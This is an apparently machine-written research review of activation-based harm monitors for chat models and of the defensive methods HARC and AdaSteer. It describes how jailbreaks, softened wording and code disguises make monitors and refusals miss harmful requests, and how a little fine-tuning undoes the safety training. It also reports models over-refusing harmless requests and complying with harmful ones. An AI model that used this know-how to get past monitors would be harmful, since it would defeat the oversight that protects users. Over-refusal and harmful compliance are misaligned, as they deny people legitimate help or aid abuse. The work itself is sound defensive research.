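Detection was almost equally good with and without the refusal direction, with AUROCs within 0.003 of each other. Directions he computed on the chat models also worked on the edited ones, with AUROC falling by no more than 0.003. He had reported much the same in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), where the AUROCs of two edited models were within 0.002 and 0.005 of the originals.

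He tested only plainly worded English requests, with no jailbreaks or longer conversations. Removing the refusal direction left the signal for obvious harm intact in these tests, but they don't show whether the signal would also remain when a request is disguised.

Llorente-Saguer also found a flaw in AdvBench and Alpaca that affects any monitor built from them. In his copies, every AdvBench request ended with a punctuation mark and almost no Alpaca instruction did. A classifier that looked only at the final mark separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99, so he removed the marks before computing anything. Latent Guard uses the same two collections and reads the final token of the request, where such a difference would have the most effect. Some of the harmful requests that Zhao and colleagues print have no full stop, so their data may be less affected.

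### The harm direction depends on how one reads it

The harm direction in these experiments differs from the one Zhao and colleagues used. They read the activation at one token, while Llorente-Saguer combined the activations of all the tokens in the request by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each position of the vector. If a request had two tokens with activations (1, 5) and (4, 2), the pooled activation would be (4, 5).

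To see how much this choice matters, he compared two directions in the same layer of each chat model, one from max-pooling and one from the last template token, where Arditi and colleagues compute the refusal direction. Both separated harmful from harmless requests with AUROCs between 0.99 and 1.00 for nearly every model, but the angle between them averaged about 73 degrees. When he removed the template-token direction from the activations and fitted a new max-pooled direction, the AUROC changed by at most 0.02.

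The large angle fits the view that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, but Llorente-Saguer concludes more cautiously that the two directions could belong to separate features or reflect the same one.

A monitor must therefore process the reference examples and new requests in exactly the same way. Changes to the model can also matter. In Gemma-3, the harm directions of the base and chat versions were 73 degrees apart, compared with 17 to 39 degrees in the other three models. Llorente-Saguer found that the base version's direction caught 17.5% of harmful requests when applied to the chat version, at a 1% false alarm rate, whereas the chat version's own direction caught 75.1%.

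## Whether the harmfulness signal is more faithful than the refusal

The argument for using the harmfulness signal combines three claims:

- **Independence:** the signal doesn't simply follow the model's decision to refuse.
- **Detection:** it identifies harmful requests better than the refusal does.
- **Belief:** it is what the model "thinks" about the request.

A harmfulness signal may be independent of the model's refusals, detect harm accurately, or reflect the model's own assessment, and each of these can be true without the others. A keyword filter is independent of refusals, but it may detect harm badly and does not measure the model's assessment. If a model assesses requests poorly, a signal that accurately reflects its assessment would also detect harm poorly.

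### The case for the signal

Zhao and colleagues argue that models often assess a request correctly even when they respond to it wrongly. They cite their steering results and the fact that harmfulness scores often stayed correct under over-refusal, jailbreaks and fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuning a model to comply may mostly change the style of its responses without changing its assessment of requests.

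They see a precedent in work on truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found that classifiers trained on a model's activations distinguished true statements from false ones more reliably than the model's own outputs, which can be biased by superficial features such as sentence length.

However, much of this evidence comes from requests that the model wrongly answered or refused. If a test contains only successful jailbreaks and over-refusals, the model's decision to refuse or comply is always wrong, so even random guessing would be more accurate. A fair comparison also needs requests that the model handles correctly, because the harmfulness signal may be wrong on some of those.

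### Judgment and plan

Mishra and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026 on 15 open chat models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, with up to 32 billion parameters. They tested 38 methods of turning activations into a harm score. These included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and refusal directions, at both the last instruction token and the last template token.

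They treat the score that a monitor computes from model $m$ for a request $x$ as a mixture:

$$s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + \varepsilon$$

$J_m$ is the judgment, which combines features of the request that bear on harm, such as its topic, the act it asks for and the context. $P_m$ is the plan, which rises with the model's probability of refusing. The weights $a_m$ and $b_m$ set how much the judgment and the plan contribute to the score, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A monitor counts as faithful if its score depends mostly on the judgment.

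Suppose a persuasive harmful request scores 0.8 on the model's harmfulness judgment but 0.1 on its plan to refuse, because the model is about to answer. A harmless request that the model wrongly refuses scores 0.1 on judgment and 0.9 on the plan. A monitor that uses only the judgment score ranks the two requests correctly. Using only the plan score reverses the order, and so does averaging the two scores, which gives 0.45 for the harmful request and 0.5 for the harmless one.

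Nobody can calculate the weights from the scores alone, because the model's judgment and its plan depend on the same features of the request. High accuracy doesn't reveal the weights either, because harm and refusal mostly coincide on ordinary requests, so both kinds of monitor do well.

### The disagreement statistic

Requests that some models refuse and others answer can help show whether a score reflects only the request or the model's plan for responding to it. One of the researchers' test prompts asks for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answers it, while Gemma-3-12B refuses because of the word "murder". A score that reflects the plan should be higher for Gemma than for Llama, but there is no reason to expect that difference if the score reflects only the request.

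To measure this, the researchers take all the requests on which models A and B disagree. $\pi_{AB}$ is the AUROC of A's score for A's own refusals, which is the chance that a request A refused scores higher than one it answered. $\pi_{BA}$ is the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Here is an invented example with four requests:

| Request | Model A | Model B | Score that ignores the model | A's own reading | B's own reading |
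|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Answers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Refuses | Answers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Answers | Refuses | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Answers | Refuses | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The score that does not depend on the model is the same for A and B. For A, the refused request scores higher in three of the four pairs of a refused and an answered request, so $\pi_{AB}$ is 0.75. B refuses exactly the requests that A answers, so $\pi_{BA}$ is 0.25 and the statistic is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0. With each model's own readings, the refused request scores higher in three of the four pairs for both models, so the statistic is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5.

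Any score that ignores the model gives exactly 0. A large difference in how often the two models refuse also doesn't affect the result, because it raises one AUROC as much as it lowers the other.

To see how a measure of only the decision to refuse would score, the researchers used each model's probability of starting its reply with one of eight openers, such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". This scored 0.45 on one test set and 0.49 on another. Both scores are well below 1 because the refusal labels come from the whole reply and are noisy on requests where models disagree. A more complete measure of the decision could score higher.

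If all the models had the same tendency to refuse a request, a score that followed this tendency would pass the test as independent.

### Independence at the two tokens

The researchers first applied the test to Latent Guard, using 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts that the models varied in refusing. They left two models out of the disagreement statistic because an audit found that their refusal labels were mostly wrong on these requests. That left 78 pairs of models. The table gives medians:

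| Measure | Last instruction token | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the model's own refusals, harmful requests | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Same, among requests that equally many other models refuse | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| AUROC for the model's own refusals, harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Same, among requests that equally many other models refuse | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement statistic | 0.04 | 0.23 |

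At the last instruction token, the score predicts refusals among harmful requests, but so did a word-based classifier that never saw the models, with an AUROC of 0.62. Every model is more likely to refuse requests that look more harmful. An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of refusal by 2.4, or by 1.15 after the researchers controlled for how many other models refused the request.

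At the last template token, the score follows the individual model's decision much more closely. This is evidence from many more models than Zhao and colleagues tested, and it supports their distinction between the two tokens.

The disagreement test also provides better evidence than their clustering test, which removed the template markers after harmful requests to collect examples that the model answered. When Mishra and colleagues repeated that step, the number of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B seemed to accept rose from 39 to 226, but the share it actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%. Most of the extra replies were incoherent text that contained no refusal phrase. The disagreement test uses the normal template, so it doesn't have this problem.

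The layer matters as well as the token. In the first 40% of the layers, Latent Guard's score at the last template token was as independent of the decision to refuse as its score at the last instruction token. The template-token score began to follow the decision about halfway through the network.

In six of the 15 models, the harmfulness score at the last instruction token was still higher for harmless requests that the model refused than for comparable ones it answered. Most of these six models refuse a lot, so the score is least independent of refusal in the models where that independence would matter most for monitoring over-refusal.

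### Comparison at a matched false-alarm rate

Refusal can serve as a harm detector if every refused request counts as flagged, but its hit rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones when they replaced letters in the requests with lookalike characters.

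Mishra and colleagues therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused, and then compared the shares of harmful requests caught. They used 2,248 requests that people or models had reworded to make their surface misleading:

- 662 harmful requests in slang, dialect, technical terms or misspelled text
- 750 harmful requests with a persuasive justification
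- 300 harmful requests inside jailbreak-style wrappers
- 300 harmless requests inside the same kind of wrappers
- 236 everyday instructions with one or two alarming words added

The typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Nearly every monitor had been almost perfect on requests like its training examples, but on this set they differed widely:

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at the refusal's false-alarm rate |
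|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | — | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard as published, last instruction token | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard with 2,000 examples per class, last instruction token | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe, last instruction token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| TF-IDF classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard as published, last template token | 0.78 | 43.9% |

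A TF-IDF classifier counts the words and word pairs in a request, gives more weight to rare ones, and uses nothing from the chat model. It had a higher AUROC than the published Latent Guard in all 15 models. It had 20 times as many training examples, but Latent Guard improved only from 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on as many.

TF-IDF, which counts words, had no advantage over Latent Guard at the strict threshold, where both caught about the same share of harmful requests and did worse than the refusal. Latent Guard as published, at the last instruction token, caught fewer harmful requests than the refusal in 13 models and more in none.

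A trained probe performed better on the same activations, but it only about matched a classifier trained on the same examples with sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarise the meaning of a text. On requests with a persuasive justification, however, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, and it was reliably higher in all 15 models. The activations therefore contain useful information about persuasive requests that the embeddings lack, though extracting it took 2,000 labelled examples of each class.

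The results also show that the harmfulness signal seems to survive jailbreaks partly because it responds to their unusual wording. When the researchers set the thresholds on ordinary harmless requests instead, the probe flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreak-style requests that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded requests, and Latent Guard flagged 30%, although the models had refused only 4.5% of them.

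Harm can still be recognised in the text of these requests. Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe that judges a request against a written definition of harm, reached an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 66.8% of the harmful requests. It requires a separate call for each request, and TypeSafe hasn't published its size or training data, so the researchers treat it as an upper reference rather than an alternative to low-compute monitors.

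### Where the gain at the last template token comes from

Latent Guard at the last template token caught 44% of the harmful requests, compared with 32% for the refusal. To see where this gain comes from, let $\hat\pi$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The monitor catches a share $h_{\text{ref}}$ of those and a share $h_{\text{ans}}$ of the ones the model answers, so it catches $\hat\pi h_{\text{ref}} + (1-\hat\pi)h_{\text{ans}}$ in total. Subtracting the refusal's own share gives the gain:

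$$\Delta = -\hat\pi\,(1-h_{\text{ref}}) + (1-\hat\pi)\,h_{\text{ans}}$$

At the median values, the model refuses 32% of requests ($\hat\pi$), and the monitor catches 94% of the refused requests ($h_{\text{ref}}$) and 18% of the answered ones ($h_{\text{ans}}$). Compared with refusal, the monitor therefore misses 32% × 6% = 2% of all requests and catches an additional 68% × 18% = 12%, for a net gain of 10 percentage points.

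This doesn't match the 12-point difference between 44% and 32%, and the median of the models' own gains is smaller still, at 7.4 points. The figures differ because each is a median across 15 models, and the model in the middle for one quantity is not necessarily in the middle for another. For a single model, the formula works up to rounding:

| Model | Refused $\hat\pi$ | $h_{\text{ref}}$ | $h_{\text{ans}}$ | Gain from the formula | Reported gain |
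|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.325 | 0.95 | 0.24 | +0.146 | +0.147 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.637 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.033 | −0.031 |

Llama-3-8B refused the most, so the monitor had few answered requests to catch and more refused ones to miss. The gain was clearly positive in 12 of the 15 models and clearly negative in none.

All of the gain comes from harmful requests that the researchers counted as answered. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. If a model replied that no credible evidence supports a stereotype, it had declined to argue for the stereotype, but the reply counted as an answer because the list had no such phrase. An external language model checked 135 replies to harmful requests that had counted as answers, and judged that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were refusals worded differently, or partial or sanitised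 replies.

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful requests and the phrase list finds 320 refusals. The monitor catches 301 of those and 122 of the other 680, for a total of 423, so it seems to catch 103 more requests than the model refuses. If 60 of the 122 were really refusals in other words, the model refused at least 380 requests, and the monitor's gain is at most 43. Correct labelling would probably also add refusals of harmless requests, which would allow the monitor more false alarms, so the true gain could be larger or smaller than 43.

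Some of the gain appears to be real. The researchers read the openings of 12 replies to harmful requests that the monitor had flagged and the phrase list had counted as answers. About half were hedged or sanitised, two were refusals, and three or four complied outright. Twelve replies are too few to estimate how much of the gain would remain under better labels.

### Why the gain looks like a better reading of the decision

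Even if a monitor does detect harmful requests better than the model's refusals do, it may be reading the model's plan to refuse rather than a separate judgment of harm. A reply is either a refusal or not, but a score for that plan can also show that the model came close to refusing.

Mishra and colleagues found two further signs of this. First, four refusal directions, built to separate requests a model refuses from those it answers, caught 40% to 45% of the harmful requests, about as many as Latent Guard at the same token. Second, probes at the last template token got worse when trained on more examples labelled by harm. With 100 examples per class, the linear probe caught 8.2 percentage points more than the refusal did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer. Its disagreement statistic fell from 0.25 to 0.12 over the same range, so the probe lost its advantage as it moved away from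 the refusal decision.

The same pattern held across all 38 readers. Readers with a disagreement statistic of at least 0.25 had median gains of 4 to 10 percentage points over the refusal. Those at 0.18 or below gained at most 3 points, and no reader had a statistic between 0.18 and 0.25.

The pattern is partly due to the measure. A score that follows the model's decision will catch nearly every request that the model refuses, so the loss in the formula is close to zero. An independent monitor misses more of those requests, and each miss adds to its loss even though the model would have refused the request anyway. The comparison therefore shows whether a monitor could replace the refusal. An operator would normally use both, and would then need to know how many answered requests the monitor catches and how many extra false alarms it raises.

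### Alarming but harmless requests

Independent readings at the last instruction token detected harmful requests clearly better than the refusal did in one situation, when the researchers set the thresholds using only the 236 everyday instructions with alarming words. In that case, the linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class caught 47 percentage points more harmful requests than the refusal did. The best sentence-embedding classifier and Llama Guard 3 each caught only about 3 points more.

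This means the probe could ignore alarming words in harmless requests and still detect harm. Its harmless training examples came largely from collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it had many chances to learn this. But the embedding classifiers were trained on the same examples and didn't learn it, which suggests that the activations hold information that the embeddings lack.

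The probe did worse than the refusal on harmless requests inside jailbreak-style wrappers. At the same threshold, it flagged 59% of them, while the models refused about 4%. For example, Qwen3-8B answered a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science that was wrapped in a fictitious system upgrade addressed to a "privileged AI", but the probe flagged it. When the researchers set the thresholds on these wrapped requests instead, the probe's detection rate for harmful requests was about 8 percentage points lower than the refusal's.

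Which threshold is better depends on an operator's traffic. A service whose users often write about killing processes or shooting films might accept the tradeoff, especially if harmless users rarely send anything that looks like a jailbreak. A harmfulness signal that is independent of refusal can also still raise false alarms on single words. At the last instruction token, Latent Guard flagged the request for synonyms for "happy" on Llama-3-8B, although the model answered it. At the last template token, it flagged the same request on Gemma-3-12B, reproducing that model's over-refusal.

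### The wording objection

If the signal at the last instruction token doesn't follow the model's decision, it may instead follow the words of the request. Mishra and colleagues attribute this objection to Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), who they say argue in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that a difference of means at that token can reflect vocabulary.

The objection is plausible because the last template token starts out identical for every request, as Li and colleagues note, while the last instruction token varies. It might be "bomb" in one request and "cake" in another, so its activations differ before the model has computed anything. Averaging over many requests reduces this effect only if the final words of harmful and harmless requests are similar overall.

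The TF-IDF classifier supports the objection because it can separate many reworded requests using word counts alone. Sentence-embedding classifiers also perform as well as the probes, so most of what the probes detect is available from the text without the chat model.

But a judgment based on a request's wording can still be good, because a person would also have to judge the request from its words. The signal would be more suspect if it depended on features of the wording that have nothing to do with harm.

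Karne identifies one such feature, explicitness, which is how directly a request states its aim. In his experiments, softer wording weakened both the harm signal and the refusal, and it also made all seven of his monitors flag fewer requests. Each monitor was 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the model refused as one it answered.

One researcher tested whether explicitness alone changes a monitor's verdict, using Qwen3Guard, a text classifier from Alibaba. He computed the average change in the classifier's activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request. He then added that change to its activations while it read indirect requests that the chat model had answered, leaving the text the same.

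| What Karne added to the activations | Requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% |
| The full change from indirect to blunt | 100% |
| The same change without its harm component | 85% |
| The change from indirect to blunt in harmless requests | 96% |
| A random direction of the same length | 26% |

A change computed only from harmless text made the classifier flag almost every request, so its verdict depends heavily on bluntness itself. Karne cautions that the result covers only one classifier and one kind of intervention, and that removing a single harm direction may leave information about harm elsewhere in the activations.

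The dependence on wording is at least partly a result of training. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on harmful requests at all three levels of bluntness raised its catch rate on answered indirect requests from 24% to 98%, but it then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests at all three levels to the training data lowered the catch rate to 89% and the share of harmless requests flagged to 1.1%. This fine-tuning was not tried on monitors that read a chat model's activations.

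### How a signal can be independent and still fail with the refusal

Karne measured Latent Guard at the last instruction token and found that it was much weaker on requests the model answers. This seems to conflict with the finding that the signal at that token is largely independent of the refusal, but the two studies measure different kinds of dependence.

The disagreement statistic removes effects that all the models share, so it stays near 0 if softer wording lowers the harm signal in every model and also makes every model more likely to answer. Karne's comparison includes this shared effect. A monitor can therefore contain almost no trace of a particular model's decision and still miss the requests that model answers, because the same wording misleads both.

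For an operator, the shared effect is as harmful as a direct one, and adding more monitors doesn't remove it. In Karne's tests, 15 of the 21 possible pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. The chat model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, flagging a request if any of the seven monitors flagged it let through 184 of these, while the best single monitor let through 153.

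Latent Guard alone let through 261 of them, so it caught 83 requests that the refusal missed. This contribution is modest, but it shows that a monitor can add to the refusal even when it performs worse overall.

### What "faithful" and "belief" would have to mean

Researchers use "faithful" in different senses. Zhao and colleagues mean that a model's internal representations reflect the harmfulness of a request more accurately than its reply does. Mishra and colleagues mean that a reading of those representations reflects the model's assessment of the request rather than its plan to refuse. In this second sense, a reading can be faithful but often wrong, which is roughly what they found at the last instruction token.

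"Belief" is a stronger term than either, because it implies that the assessment belongs to the model. Zhao and colleagues require only that a "belief" can be decoded from the activations. That standard is too weak, because the TF-IDF classifier can also separate harmful from harmless requests by their word counts, and nobody would say that a table of word counts holds a belief.

A stricter standard is causal use, which requires that changing the signal changes what the model does. The reply inversion task provides some evidence of this for Qwen2, although a rerun with better controls failed on Llama-3.1-8B. Causal use isn't enough by itself either, because the refusal direction also changes what a model does and need not represent any view about harm. Even influence over a harm verdict isn't enough, since Karne changed a classifier's verdict on harm with a direction computed from harmless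 text.

The case for calling the harmfulness signal a belief would be more convincing if the signal followed harm when the wording changed, and if altering it changed the model's answers about harm as well as its refusals. So far the evidence is strongest for the effects of altering the signal and weak for its consistency across wordings. But a model may also be mistaken about harm. If it doesn't recognise the danger in a persuasive request, a low reading would correctly reflect its assessment, and the missed detection wouldn't count against calling the reading a belief.

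A disagreement statistic near 0 rules out the possibility that the reading only reports the model's own plan, but a score with no connection to the model would also give 0, so the result doesn't help to settle this. A better test would replace refusals with the models' answers to a direct question about whether a request is harmful. When two models answer differently, a reading of each model's assessment should follow that model's own answer, so the statistic should be positive. This test would still be imperfect, because training also shapes how a model answers such questions.

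The persuasive requests would be a good place to start asking models directly whether a request is harmful. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B each answered between 366 and 568 of the 750 without Latent Guard, at either token, or Llama Guard 3 flagging them. Gemma, for example, explained common techniques for creating fake invoices when the question was presented as fraud prevention. If Gemma called that request harmful when asked directly, the Latent Guard readings would be missing a judgment the model can make. If it called the request harmless, the low readings might accurately reflect the model's mistaken judgment.

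## Training models so that recognised harm leads to refusal

When a model represents a request as harmful but still answers it, developers can try to repair the link between recognising harm and refusing, whether or not the harmfulness signal counts as a belief. They can retrain the model so that its harmfulness and refusal signals both rise on harmful requests. Without retraining, they can use the harmfulness signal to decide how strongly to steer the model towards refusing.

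### HARC's training objective

Chua and colleagues designed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) after finding that persona prompts suppressed the refusal signal in Llama, while rewritten prompts suppressed the harmfulness signal. They reasoned that if both signals were active on every harmful request, an attack would have to suppress both to succeed.

The method uses LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In Llama-3.1-8B these matrices hold 84 million numbers, about 1% of the model's size. For a harmful request, the training loss at a chosen layer is

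$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction, and the target $m$ is 0.5. For a harmless request, neither direction should be active:

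$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

This is a hinge loss, which penalises a cosine only while it is on the wrong side of its target. Suppose a harmful request has cosines of 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal. The harmfulness term is 0 and the refusal term is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. A harmless request with cosines of 0.2 and −0.1 has a loss of 0.2, all from the harmfulness term, so training lowers only that signal.

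The researchers apply the same loss to the reply, using the two reply directions and the average activation over the reply's first 32 tokens. They do this to catch requests that the model represents as harmless until it starts to answer them.

Despite the method's name, its loss does not directly link the harmfulness and refusal signals. Each term depends on a single cosine, so a model could meet both targets by learning two unconnected responses to harmful requests. The researchers acknowledge that any coupling arises indirectly over many training steps. However, they found that the harmfulness and refusal directions moved closer together in the trained layers and stayed closer in later layers.

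### Choosing layers and keeping the model's abilities

HARC trains only the layers with the highest layer scores, where the four directions separate most cleanly. It starts with the top two layers and widens to four over the first 1,000 steps, so that early training disturbs the model only slightly. The four layers are 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen.

Training also changes the activations, so directions computed from the original model gradually stop matching the model being trained. Every 200 steps of the 4,000-step run, the researchers recompute all four directions and blend them with the previous ones, giving the new directions a weight of 0.3. They then rescore the layers.

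Two more terms complete the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{reply}} + 10\,L_{\text{KL}} + L_{\text{refusal}}$$

$L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's next-word probabilities on harmless requests have drifted from the original model's. The researchers gave it ten times the weight of the other terms because they considered general ability the easiest thing for fine-tuning to damage. $L_{\text{refusal}}$ trains the model to explicitly refuse harmful requests.

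### Results against other methods

The researchers tested 100 prompts from each of four attacks: PAIR, CodeAttack, PAP (which rewrites requests as persuasive appeals) and DeepInception (which places them in nested fiction). GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies). The reported "attack success rate" is the average grade rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not the share of attacks that succeeded. On Llama, HARC scored 0.092, which corresponds to an average grade of about 1.4, and the original model scored 0.430, which corresponds to about 2.7.

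One of the six baselines is the original model. The others are:

- fine-tuning on written refusals to the same harmful requests
- DPO, which trains on pairs of replies so that the model favours the safe one
- Circuit Breakers and RepBend, which push activations for harmful text away from where the original model places them
- CAST, which adds a refusal vector while the model runs if the request meets a condition

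The ability score averages five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction-following and conversation.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: attack score | XSTest refusals | Ability | Qwen-2.5-7B: attack score | XSTest refusals | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 0.109 | 0.668 | 0.632 | 0.091 | 0.714 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.239 | 0.647 | 0.257 | 0.339 | 0.630 |
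| DPO | 0.067 | 0.488 | 0.645 | 0.324 | 0.165 | 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 0.113 | 0.666 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.701 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.878 | 0.551 | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.559 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.026 | 0.717 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 0.100 | 0.660 | 0.260 | 0.057 | 0.711 |

RepBend gave Qwen the lowest attack score, but the trained model also refused every harmless XSTest question, so the attack score means little without the other two columns. HARC lowered the attack score on both models, reduced refusals of harmless questions, and left ability almost unchanged.

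Chua and colleagues describe HARC as the only method that does no worse than the original model on attacks, over-refusal or ability. On Llama, Circuit Breakers nearly met the same standard, because it also lowered average over-refusal across two test sets and its ability score was only 0.002 below the original model's. HARC's advantage is much larger on Qwen, where Circuit Breakers trained poorly even after the researchers adjusted its settings. Adding DPO after HARC nearly eliminated successful attacks on Llama but doubled HARC's attack score on Qwen, so the combination isn't reliably better.

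### What each part of the loss contributes

The researchers also trained versions of HARC with some terms missing. The attack scores below are averages over PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack but not DeepInception, so they differ from the scores above.

| Terms in the loss | Llama: attack score | Llama: XSTest refusals | Qwen: attack score | Qwen: XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal text only | 0.180 | 0.239 | 0.312 | 0.339 |
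| Refusal text and KL | 0.233 | 0.065 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| Same, plus prompt directions | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| Same, plus reply directions | 0.113 | 0.078 | 0.217 | 0.104 |
| All terms (HARC) | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Much of the low over-refusal comes from the KL term, which doesn't use either direction. Adding training on the directions roughly halves the attack score.

The case for training on the reply as well as the prompt is weaker. Against attacks, prompt directions alone did as well as the full method on Llama and better on Qwen. In both models, the full method scored worse on CodeAttack than either kind of direction alone, even though the reply loss should help most there because CodeAttack hides the harm in the prompt. Using both kinds of direction reduces over-refusal on Qwen, but on Llama the difference from prompt directions alone is about one question.

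### Larger models

HARC also worked on two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but the researchers did not run the other methods on models that large. CoCoNot, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-70B: before → after | Qwen-2.5-72B: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attack score, all four attacks | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.523 → 0.148 |
| Attack score, CodeAttack only | 0.688 → 0.242 | 0.632 → 0.438 |
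| XSTest refusals | 0.048 → 0.065 | 0.004 → 0.035 |
| CoCoNot refusals | 0.020 → 0.074 | 0.027 → 0.148 |
| Ability | 0.793 → 0.795 | 0.798 → 0.785 |

At the larger scale, unlike the smaller one, HARC made both models refuse more harmless requests. Qwen went from refusing about one CoCoNot request in 37 to about one in seven, though the researchers call the result close to the original.

### Where HARC fails

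CodeAttack remained the hardest attack for HARC to defend against in all four models. After training, the activations for persona and rewritten prompts moved towards those for plain harmful requests, but the activations for code prompts stayed close to those for harmless requests. Chua and colleagues conclude that HARC can strengthen a harm signal but can't create one.

Their explanation is that the loss has almost no gradient, and so almost no effect on training, when an activation is at right angles to both directions. This doesn't follow from the formula. The gradient of the cosine is

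$$\nabla_h \cos(h,v) = \frac{\hat v - \cos(h,v)\,\hat h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $\hat h$ and $\hat v$ are $h$ and $v$ scaled to length one. For an activation of a given length, the gradient is largest when the cosine is 0, so code prompts would have had a strong effect on training had they been in it. The training data contained none of the CodeAttack test prompts, which is a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning on plain harmful requests probably changes how a model handles prompts that it already represents in a similar way, and it didn't represent the code prompts like that. The researchers suggest adding disguised requests to the examples used to compute the directions, but haven't tested this.

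Someone who can retrain the model can undo HARC. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama to its original behaviour, about as quickly as it undid ordinary refusal training, while Circuit Breakers lasted until about 400 examples. The researchers attribute HARC's weakness here to its narrow target, since an attacker only has to reverse a change in a small part of the activations. They also think this narrowness explains why HARC preserves the model's abilities.

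The tests of HARC also left out attackers who know about the method. The prompts came from published collections, whereas an attack such as PAIR normally keeps rewriting a request based on the target model's replies. The scores may therefore understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

### AdaSteer: using harm to set the strength of steering

*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a model's activations while it runs instead of retraining it. Adding the refusal direction at the same strength for every request would make the model refuse harmless ones too, so AdaSteer sets the strength for each request.

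AdaSteer's directions avoid the original recipe's mixing of harm with refusal. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. The harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests that the model answered. Each comparison holds the other property fixed, although both use the last token of the input, where the signals are most likely to be mixed.

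The position of a request along each direction sets a steering strength through a fitted straight line:

$$\lambda_r = w_r\, pos_r + b_r, \qquad \lambda_c = w_c\, pos_h + b_c$$

$\lambda_r$ controls the push towards refusal and $\lambda_c$ a counter-push towards compliance, which is larger for requests that look harmless. The counter-push does not use the harmfulness direction itself. As *PatchBench* (2026), a study of the side effects of activation patching, also describes it, AdaSteer uses the projection of that direction onto the refusal direction. With $d_r$ and $d_h$ for the two directions, the complete change is therefore

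$$h' = h + \left(\lambda_r + \lambda_c\, d_r^{\top} d_h\right) d_r$$

AdaSteer measures a model's activation along two directions but shifts it along only one. The harmfulness measurement helps determine how far to shift it, and the model's representation of harm changes only as a side effect.

A reading of the harmfulness direction is needed because the refusal direction doesn't separate jailbreaks from harmless requests. Among the requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered, seven kinds of jailbreak averaged between −75 and −26 on the refusal direction, and three sets of harmless requests averaged between −51 and −41. On the harmfulness direction, where positive numbers mean harmless, the jailbreaks averaged between −26 and −13 and the harmless sets between 6 and 18.

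The table shows the percentage of jailbreak prompts that each model resisted, and the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding questions from XSTest and OKTest that it answered.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted: original | AdaSteer | AdaSteer without the counter-push | Harmless answered: original | AdaSteer | AdaSteer without the counter-push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 94.4 | 97.9 | 74.4 |
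| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 95.0 | 91.1 | 79.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3 | 85.9 | 92.1 | 86.3 | 92.8 | 90.2 |

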